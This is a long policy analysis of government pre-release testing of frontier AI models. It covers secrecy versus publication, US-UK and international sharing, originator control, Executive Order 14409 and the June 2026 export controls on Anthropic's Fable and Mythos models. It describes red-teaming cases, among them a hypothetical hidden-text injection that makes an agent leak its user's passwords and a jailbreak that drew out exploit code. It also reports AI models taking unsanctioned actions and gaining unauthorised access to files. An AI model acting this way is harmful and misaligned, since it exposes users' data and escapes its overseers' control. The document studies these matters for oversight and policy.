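There may be more reason to keep the threshold for coverage secret, since a developer that knew it exactly could adjust a model to score just below it. Withholding it from the public does little to prevent this, though, because the order lets officials share the threshold with developers when they think it appropriate.

Trade secrets are a good reason for silence before a model's release but usually a weak one afterwards, when competitors can test the product themselves. Some models are never released, though. NIST's total included several that were unreleased at the time, and most models built for exempt research under a treaty would probably stay unreleased. A laboratory studying how models deceive their overseers might build dozens of them and sell none, so there would be no release date at which secrecy would end.

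Publishing results could also discourage candour, because companies take part by choice and may hand over less if they expect to read about their failures in the newspapers. This is plausible, but the British experience is some evidence against it. The UK institute published its results on Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Anthropic still let it test Mythos 5 a few months later. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the US institute's role when it was known for its public reports.

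However, these examples mostly involve capability scores, and a company may not mind the public learning that its model is exceptionally good at something, even hacking. It would probably object more to a report that named it as having the worst safeguards in the industry. The joint report on Sonnet did publish embarrassing jailbreak results, but softened them by noting that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

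### The case against secrecy

Outsiders can correct a report only if they can read it. For example, GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score is 21.4% in the report on that model but 24% in the later assessment of Kimi K3. The later assessment does not explain the difference, though the testers may have used different settings. The difference is small and changes no conclusion, but a similar one near a threshold could decide whether a model needs special controls, and in a secret report only a few people could notice it.

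Governments can answer that secret work can still be reviewed. Specialists from two security agencies read the records of o1's attempts in 2024, and the British and American institutes have checked some of each other's results. Such reviewers may even do better than the public, because they can see every step the model took, and public reports rarely print that record in full. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press for its November report on the institute that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way.

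Secret review can probably catch most technical errors, but it is less likely to catch those that everyone involved has a reason to overlook. For example, a reviewer from a friendly agency may hesitate to embarrass the testers or delay an important American product.

Accountability is a separate problem, because a technically perfect test can still lead to a bad decision. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said in the same report that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". A legislature can do some of this scrutiny in private, and the five senators' offer to accept a classified annex shows that they did not expect everything to be public. But private scrutiny requires the executive to cooperate, and Budd and Khanna, who are from opposite parties, both relied on press reports for what they knew about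 the halt.

The Associated Press compared AI testing with car crash testing, where the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. The comparison supports publishing ratings but not methods. A car's crash rating doesn't help anyone cause an accident, but a detailed account of how a model's safeguards failed can help someone defeat them.

Discretion over publication also invites political use. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in an exercise run under ARIA, the NIST programme with the public contract, found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter said NIST withheld the finished report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former employee said publishing such studies had been very difficult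 even under President Biden. NIST declined to comment. Some of the 139 methods may have been too dangerous to publish, but company representatives attended the exercise, so the developers could have started fixing the problems long before a report came out.

Accurate reports can also mislead if officials choose which ones to publish after seeing the results. All five assessments that the US institute published between September 2025 and July 2026 were of Chinese models, and all five found that the model trailed the best American ones. Nothing suggests the findings were wrong, but a reader who relied on them would learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese safeguards than about those of American ones. An institute would be more believable if it announced in advance which kinds of test it would publish, because it could not then drop results it disliked.

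### Delayed, redacted and pooled reports

Between full publication and silence, a government can publish later, publish with parts removed, or publish only totals.

Disclosure of a weakness can be delayed if the developer can repair it, but the delay needs a deadline or it becomes permanent. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives those companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A developer might need longer to retrain a model, but it should have to ask for an extension and give a reason. The UK institute promised in 2024 to share more "in due course", but it does not seem to have published a separate report on the first unreleased model it tested.

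Scores don't need to be held back as long. The joint report on Sonnet appeared four weeks after the model's release, and the one on o1 appeared after 13 days. The assessment of Kimi K3 appeared a week after release, although it was preliminary and covered only hacking. The institute can publish faster on Chinese models like Kimi K3 because it owes their developers no confidentiality. Even so, if a score took several months to publish, the delay would mostly be due to negotiation, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

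Redaction keeps more of the useful detail, but a gap in a report can reveal what it is meant to hide. If an institute publishes every reassuring result and redacts every alarming one, readers will soon treat a redaction as a warning, and so will criminals looking for the most helpful model. The institute can avoid this by withholding the same subject for every model, whatever the result. But if that subject is biological weapons, the public learns nothing about one of the risks it has most reason to fear. A sensible compromise would be to state for every model whether the testers completed the biology tests and whether the developer has fixed any problems they found.

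Pooling results hides how each company performed, which is also its main weakness. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find in some areas, but a hospital cannot use it to choose between two models, and it puts no pressure on the worst developer to improve.

It is also hard to keep a developer anonymous by pooling results from a small group. Suppose an institute reports an average score of 40% for five models and then, a month later, 45% for six. The scores add up to 200 points in the first case and 270 in the second, so the new model must have scored 70%. Pooling works better in American aviation, where pilots and other staff send confidential reports of mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. That works partly because there are so many pilots. There are only a handful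 of leading AI developers, so an institute would have to combine results over longer periods or round them heavily, and both make the figures less useful.

For models on the market, a timetable fixed in advance seems better than any one of these methods. The institute would publish scores under the model's name at release, and describe weaknesses once they were fixed or a deadline had passed, whichever came first. It would withhold working attacks as long as they might still succeed against other models.

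For models that never reach the market, totals may be the most an institute can safely publish. It could report how many models it tested, on which subjects, how many serious weaknesses it reported, and how many were still open after six months. NIST's figure of "more than 40" is one such total, but readers cannot tell from it whether any of the tests led to a repair.

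## Passing models and findings to other governments

A finding too dangerous to publish may still be useful to another government, especially one whose ministries and hospitals run the same model. Britain and the United States have shared such findings since 2024, but seem to have shared few with anyone else. In September 2026 it became clear that Britain's early access to American models depended partly on the White House.

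### The British and American partnership

The two institutes signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024. The AI Safety Institute's one-sentence notice, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, lists joint tests of advanced models, shared research, shared model access and staff transfers.

Sharing test results, giving access to a model and transferring staff carry different risks. The second government learns one thing about the model from a test result, but with access it can look for whatever it likes. Staff transfers are harder to control than either, because an engineer who spends six months at the other institute learns its methods and still knows them after going home.

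The first documented transfer came within three months. The UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and then "shared their results with the US AI Safety Institute", according to an Anthropic post quoted by MeriTalk. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called the early handover rare and understood that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given the British any models so far. There is no public evidence that Britain passed on the model as well as the results.

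Neither government seems to have published a rule on who had to consent. The UK institute consented by sending the results. Anthropic probably consented too, since it announced the transfer itself, and under the English law of confidence the institute could not safely pass on anything that revealed the company's secrets without its permission. The US institute had no agreement with Anthropic until August, so in June its duties to the company came from the memorandum between the institutes and from American law.

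That law protects foreign results fairly well. The Trade Secrets Act also covers a secret that a federal employee receives from the UK. Foreign test scores may be easier to withhold from a journalist than American ones, since the US institute did not produce them. In *Stone v. Export-Import Bank* (1977), a federal appeals court treated a Soviet state bank as a "person" under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, so a score from the UK institute would probably count as information obtained from a person.

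Consent became simpler in August 2024, because OpenAI and Anthropic knew when they signed with the US institute that the British institute would also be involved. In the joint tests that autumn, both institutes examined the models themselves, so neither had to rely on the other's summary.

It is harder to follow what the governments have shared since then. In February 2025 a British minister promised that the institute's research "will be shared with our allies" (Parallel Parliament, 2025), which could cover anything from published papers to unfixed jailbreaks. The two institutes were still working together in July 2026, when they assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, but its developer had no confidentiality agreement with either of them.

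### The network of national institutes

In November 2024 a larger group met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

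Members have run at least three joint testing exercises. Testers from Britain, the United States and Singapore led the first, a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released about four months earlier. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented facts that were not in the text it was given.

For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried them on two public models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, to see whether safeguards worked outside English. The third exercise, in 2025, covered agents that might leak sensitive information, help with fraud or hack into computers. The testers used public benchmarks and models with and without downloadable weights, and concentrated on how to run such tests. As far as the published accounts show, none of the exercises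 included an unreleased model.

The exercises are useful because if a Japanese team and a Kenyan team get different scores from the same model, they need to find out whether the cause is the language, the software or the person marking the answers. A government will also trust a secret finding from abroad more if the two countries have already compared methods on a public model. But the exercises provide little evidence on whether ten governments could keep a developer's secret, because the developers had already published the models.

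Under the next step Britain announced, other governments would likewise learn how the British run a test, but would not necessarily see the confidential findings. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the UK institute's test of Mythos Preview. Britain would work with other "middle powers", such as France, Germany and Canada, and publish its best practice on evaluation at the institutes' next meeting in July, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

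Developers have a good reason to oppose wider sharing within the network. One member, the European Union, can fine them under its AI Act. A company that tells the UK institute about a weakness to get help with it may not want the report to reach EU regulators, who could use it as evidence in a penalty case. Most other members have no comparable power, but each has its own rules on freedom of information and on what its officials may tell their police and intelligence services.

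The UK institute also reached a separate agreement with Australia in 2026. Two parties can agree on who may see what, and trace a leak, more easily than a larger group can. But the agreement cannot by itself entitle Britain to pass on an American company's secrets.

### The case of Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 was generally available. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, which lets vetted researchers do cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks, only to selected American organisations, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

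About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. British testers could still try Fable 5.1 once it was on sale. But testing Fable partly means testing its safeguards, and they would have learned more from Mythos about what an attacker could gain by defeating them.

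Anthropic's public explanation was brief. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company's launch post, which said that only "a set of US organisations" had the model and that Anthropic was coordinating with the American government to widen access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to MPs that Anthropic had told him no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (2026). Anthropic gave the institute no reason, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

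The restriction to American customers does not explain much on its own, because, as Ticong pointed out, Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to American organisations and the UK institute still tested it. In June, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, so something changed between June and September.

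British officials suspected a "wider protectionist shift" among American AI companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release that same week. Any such shift had therefore not reached every company, since OpenAI shared a model whose hacking abilities it rated as "critical".

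Anthropic may also have lost some confidence in the institute. Mythos 5 had taken most of the unsanctioned actions on the live internet during the institute's July tests, and Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. Keeping a stronger model away from a laboratory that had just failed to contain the previous one would have been reasonable, but that would not explain why every other foreign organisation had to wait too. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

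Pressure from the White House fits the evidence better. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that in June the administration temporarily barred foreigners, including allied countries' cyber defenders, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites CNBC's sources as saying that by August new partners for the companies' restricted models needed explicit government approval. An official insisted that participation was voluntary.

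In late September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic declined to comment, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the government makes it likely that the same office had blocked Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, though this is not proven.

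The American official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". The British test of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict that policy, unless American testers had finished with Astra first. They may have, since the policy did not forbid the British from testing a model after the Americans.

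There is a case for such an order, because every additional copy or connection is another way for a model to leak, and a government might reasonably want to repair its own networks first. But the British also have networks to repair, and a second team may find weaknesses that the first one missed. If the American tests take most of the period before release, the British will finish too late for the developer to fix anything. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that the UK institute has more capacity than its American counterpart.

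Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expected more of the same. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes with early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote instead that an institute which relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would have less force over a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not yet offering there.

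Britain regained its access through negotiation. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release. In a speech quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he attributed this to several weeks of talks with the American government and the developers, including a gathering hosted by King Charles in Scotland. He named only one model that the institute was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

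OpenAI continued to cooperate with the institute. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved its hardest simulated cyberattack, which had taken five months to build (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). These reports are good evidence about OpenAI, but they do not show whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its restricted models.

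| Model | Date in 2026 | Early access for the UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Yes, according to a minister |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unconfirmed; the White House reportedly asked the companies to wait |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | Tests under way by 12 October |
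| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes, according to OpenAI |

### Originator control

Intelligence agencies have long had a rule, called originator control, that a recipient needs the source's permission before passing information on. The source keeps this right no matter how many governments already have a copy.

Suppose the US institute discovers that certain hidden text on a web page can make a popular AI agent reveal its user's passwords. It sends the UK institute the details, marked as originator-controlled. The rule has already helped, because the US institute might have sent nothing if it had expected the UK to forward the attack to every friendly government.

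The UK institute then learns that an Australian ministry uses the same agent. It cannot warn the Australians until the US government agrees, and the US government may want to ask the developer first. If the answer takes two weeks, the ministry's passwords remain at risk throughout, although an ally knows about the danger. The Australians cannot ask for the report because they don't know it exists.

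Britain could run its own test. If its staff find the weakness independently, they do not need American permission to report it, though they may still owe the developer confidentiality. But if they start from the American report and improve the attack, the new version contains American information and the restriction still applies. The UK institute would need dated records to show which findings were its own.

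The delays increase when a report combines several sources. If a report uses material from four governments, any one of them can block its release to a fifth. Even if each consents 90% of the time, and they decide independently, all four will consent only about 66% of the time.

Agencies reduce this problem by writing a second, less sensitive version of a report that they can release more widely. In the example, the US institute could let Britain tell any ally to turn off the agent's access to stored passwords until a certain date. The Australians could then protect themselves without learning how the attack works. This version is less helpful to a government that wants to check the finding for itself.

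The rule also depends on the recipient's courts. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the publication of seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The foreign secretary had argued that releasing them would damage intelligence sharing, but an American judge had already made similar findings public, which weakened that argument. Parliament restricted this kind of court-ordered disclosure in 2013.

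Sharing information without such controls can also be dangerous. A Canadian inquiry reported in 2006 that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had given American agencies information about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, without attaching conditions on its use. The United States sent Arar to Syria, where his jailers tortured him, and the inquiry concluded that American officials had very likely relied on the Canadian information. Similarly, a recipient of AI findings could use a jailbreak or a software flaw to attack someone.

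Originator control normally lets a government decide who else may see information it has supplied. Mythos 5.1 belonged to Anthropic, but the White House's reported request gave the White House a similar veto over what an American company could show an ally. A developer's home government could also block disclosure to an international body unless it had promised in advance not to.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

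On 25 September 2026, as news spread of the White House's request about British testers, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The announcement followed a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping. The two governments also agreed to hold talks that the Americans called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

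Little is public about what the channel will carry. It is still the nearest thing to confidential disclosure between the two main rivals in AI, and an incident report is probably the easiest kind of information for them to share. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's computers during a test, Washington could promptly tell Beijing that the intrusion was an accident, which computers it affected and when the company stopped it, without revealing the model's weights or a method of attack. Such an incident is plausible, since Australia's prime minister had disclosed that same week that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

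Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident. The best proof would be the full record of what the agent did, but sharing it might reveal how the model works or what the testers were looking for. The channel may therefore be most useful for small incidents, where neither side needs much proof.

The two governments also need to agree on what counts as an incident. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained event that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. Such events are rare, but AI agents often take unsanctioned actions. If each side reported all of them, serious warnings could get lost among trivial ones. Reporting only proven harm would leave out near misses like those in the UK institute's July tests.

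## Acting on a bad result, and who controls the tester

Under the agreements of August 2024, the US institute could only advise. If it found a problem, it told the developer and suggested improvements, and the developer decided whether to fix the model, delay it or release it anyway. The UK institute could also only advise. Advice is enough when both sides agree about the danger, as they did over the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but neither institute could overrule a company that disagreed.

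In June 2026 the American government tried two other approaches. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which put national-security officials in charge of a new voluntary testing scheme. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, a much older power, against two models that Anthropic had just released.

### The terms of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The Federation of American Scientists reads the text as also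 letting the NSA director decide which models cross the threshold.

The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, permitted use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the details to the framework, which is still secret.

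Under the text, the 30 days are the period before the first release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, although people often describe them as the period before public release. The public might get the model weeks later or never. Thirty days is also a maximum with no minimum, so a company that offered two days would still meet the terms.

The order has no provision for a bad result. A model is covered if it is good at hacking, whether or not its safeguards are weak, and its developer has no duty to repair or delay it. A model that hacks poorly but knows a great deal about biological weapons would not be covered. Section 3 states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under section 5, nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would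 have to rely on the general law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warned that the scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to join, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It added that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, noted that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will cross a classified threshold. The firm expected voluntary participation to become a standard that companies would find hard to ignore.

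The framework makes more sense if its main purpose is to warn the government about new hacking abilities. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends it on these grounds, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe but that a head start helps with both attack and defence. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies do not have to say whether they took part, so it is hard to know how many others did.

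### How Anthropic's models went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a public and a restricted form of the same model, on 9 June 2026. The later 5.1 versions were paired the same way.

Both governments had helped test Fable before its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

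Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the weakness after the release. They prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

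Other accounts differ on some of this. The Miami Herald reported that Amazon told the government before it told Anthropic. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) noted that Politico had quoted an unnamed source saying the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials. The warning reached the cabinet because a chief executive happened to be on the phone, and none of these accounts traces the finding to a government institute or to a test under the agreements.

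On Friday, 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Both accounts could be true, because a company could hardly train and test a new safeguard in 90 minutes.

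At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

The weakness may not have been the only reason for the letter. Herrera and Nolan cited a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The government had approved 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the jailbreak. Nobody has confirmed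 this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

### How serious the weakness was

Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic called it narrow and said it exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

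On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case. If a small, widely available model can do the same thing, blocking Fable does little to stop an attacker. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and officials may have had secret information about attackers. An independent tester could have compared the models quickly, but no account mentions the government asking the US institute to do so before Lutnick sent his letter.

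Part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score jailbreaks on four things: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into real attacks, and how easily others could find them. Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first. Such a scale would be useful, but a government should be cautious about adopting one written largely by the companies it would apply to.

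### What ended the restrictions

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Fortune (2026) quoted a letter in which Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress" on the risks. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, the US institute tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the institute's finding is hard to reconcile with the decision to restrict the models.

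Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning that the models might reach the wrong people. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had also promised to watch for security problems, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use. The repair and these promises came together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Complaints from industry may also have helped get the restrictions lifted.

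### The legal basis for the restrictions

The Commerce Department demanded a licence ten days after an order ruled out mandatory licensing. This was less contradictory in law than it looks, because the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

The government did not publish its legal reasoning. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought it had most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Officials can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United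 States as an export.

It is doubtful whether letting a foreigner send questions to a model counts as exporting it, since the weights stay on the company's servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog objected that the letter targeted the models themselves without identifying any controlled information in their answers. The government withdrew the controls after 18 days, and no court seems to have ruled on them.

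The episode changed what "voluntary" means in practice. An administration official told Axios that any future model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government first. Another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime". A developer can still decline to join the framework, but it now knows the government may restrict its model anyway.

### When a developer gains by disclosing a weakness

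Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the restrictions could discourage companies from being open with the government, according to Nolan. An unnamed source told Axios that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and either fixed the weakness or paused access. If so, a company that promptly fixes a weakness it discloses has little to fear, but it has to be confident of that before it discloses.

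All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer discovers a weakness in a model just before launch. If it discloses the weakness, the repair and a short delay cost $10 million. If it launches the model without disclosing the weakness, there is a 20% chance that somebody else will find it, which would cost the developer $100 million in emergency repairs and lost customers. A government order blocking the model would cost another $200 million. Assume that a government with the power to block models always blocks one whose developer concealed a weakness.

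| Rule | Chance of a block after disclosure | Expected cost of disclosing | Expected cost of concealing | Chance of discovery above which disclosing is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory: the government cannot block | 0% | $10 million | $20 million | 10% |
| Discretionary: the government may block | 30% | $70 million | $60 million | 23% |
| Mandatory: the government may block, and fines concealment $150 million | 30% | $70 million | $90 million | 16% |
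| Protected: the government blocks only in exceptional cases after prompt disclosure | 5% | $20 million | $60 million | 7% |

Under the discretionary rule, disclosing costs $10 million plus 30% of $200 million, for a total of $70 million. Concealing costs 20% of $300 million, or $60 million. So a developer that would have disclosed under the advisory rule now conceals the result, even though the government has more power to protect the public.

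The fine makes disclosure cheaper again only if the developer thinks it has a fair chance of being caught. A developer that put the chance at 10% would still conceal. Protection works at a lower chance of discovery because it reduces the cost of disclosing. With both, disclosing would be cheaper whenever the chance of discovery exceeded about 4%.

The developer's third option is to repair the weakness and tell nobody. In the example this costs $10 million under every rule, so disclosure is never cheaper. Quiet repair protects that developer's customers, but other companies may have the same weakness and never hear of it. A developer that can fix a weakness by itself will usually disclose it only if the law requires disclosure or if the developer gets something in return, such as government testers' help in checking the repair.

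The government's testers found most of the model weaknesses described in the public record of the testing agreements, and the developers had not already known about them. In such cases, the developer mainly decides how much access to offer. A company worried that a bad result will block a release can limit access by shortening the test, withholding the version without safeguards, or delivering the final version late.

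American aviation has long protected pilots who report their own mistakes. A pilot who reports an accidental violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. A rule for AI would need similar limits. Otherwise a company could report a serious weakness the night before a launch and claim immunity. The protection could lapse if the developer missed a repair deadline or had known about the weakness for months. The government would also need to keep its power to block a model that put many lives at risk.

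Anthropic became more open after the restrictions, but this is weak evidence against Murphy because the company was negotiating the return of its best products at the time. It promised government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and its reports on malicious use before publication. These promises show that a government can extract cooperation from a company it has just shut out of the market, but they are little help in predicting what another developer will volunteer when officials do not yet know that anything is wrong.

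The US institute belongs to the same department that imposed the controls, so a developer that shows it a weakness may wonder whether the export-control office will hear about it. There is no public evidence that the institute's findings prompted the June letter. Still, a written rule on when testers may pass a finding to the officials who can block a model would make disclosure less risky. The rule could require testers to report immediate dangers at once and give the developer time to fix everything else.

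### The independence of the American tester

A tester can be too close to the companies or to the politicians. The US institute is exposed to both risks, partly because it is small. When the government restricted Anthropic's models, the company had recently raised $65 billion, 6,500 times the institute's $10 million annual budget. In its post about Fable's return, Anthropic also promised to provide staff to work alongside government evaluators and "a significant compute allocation" to support their work. This help should improve the tests, but it also makes the institute depend on a company it is supposed to examine.

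The institute has also had trouble keeping a director. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. A director who may leave within months is poorly placed to defend an unwelcome finding or to promise a developer how the institute will treat its secrets next year.

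Critics told the Associated Press that the staff's informal reporting to a White House office could lead officials to change or tone down findings to please the industry. The June episode suggests that political pressure can also work against a company. The administration was already in a public dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export controls. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. An independent technical assessment published at the time would have made that denial easier to believe.

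Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. This is reasonable, since the White House, the Treasury and the commerce secretary made the important decisions in June, and a tester they listened to might have improved those decisions. But White House officials also told the institute to stop publishing its assessments, and influence gained through closeness to officials lasts only as long as they want the advice.

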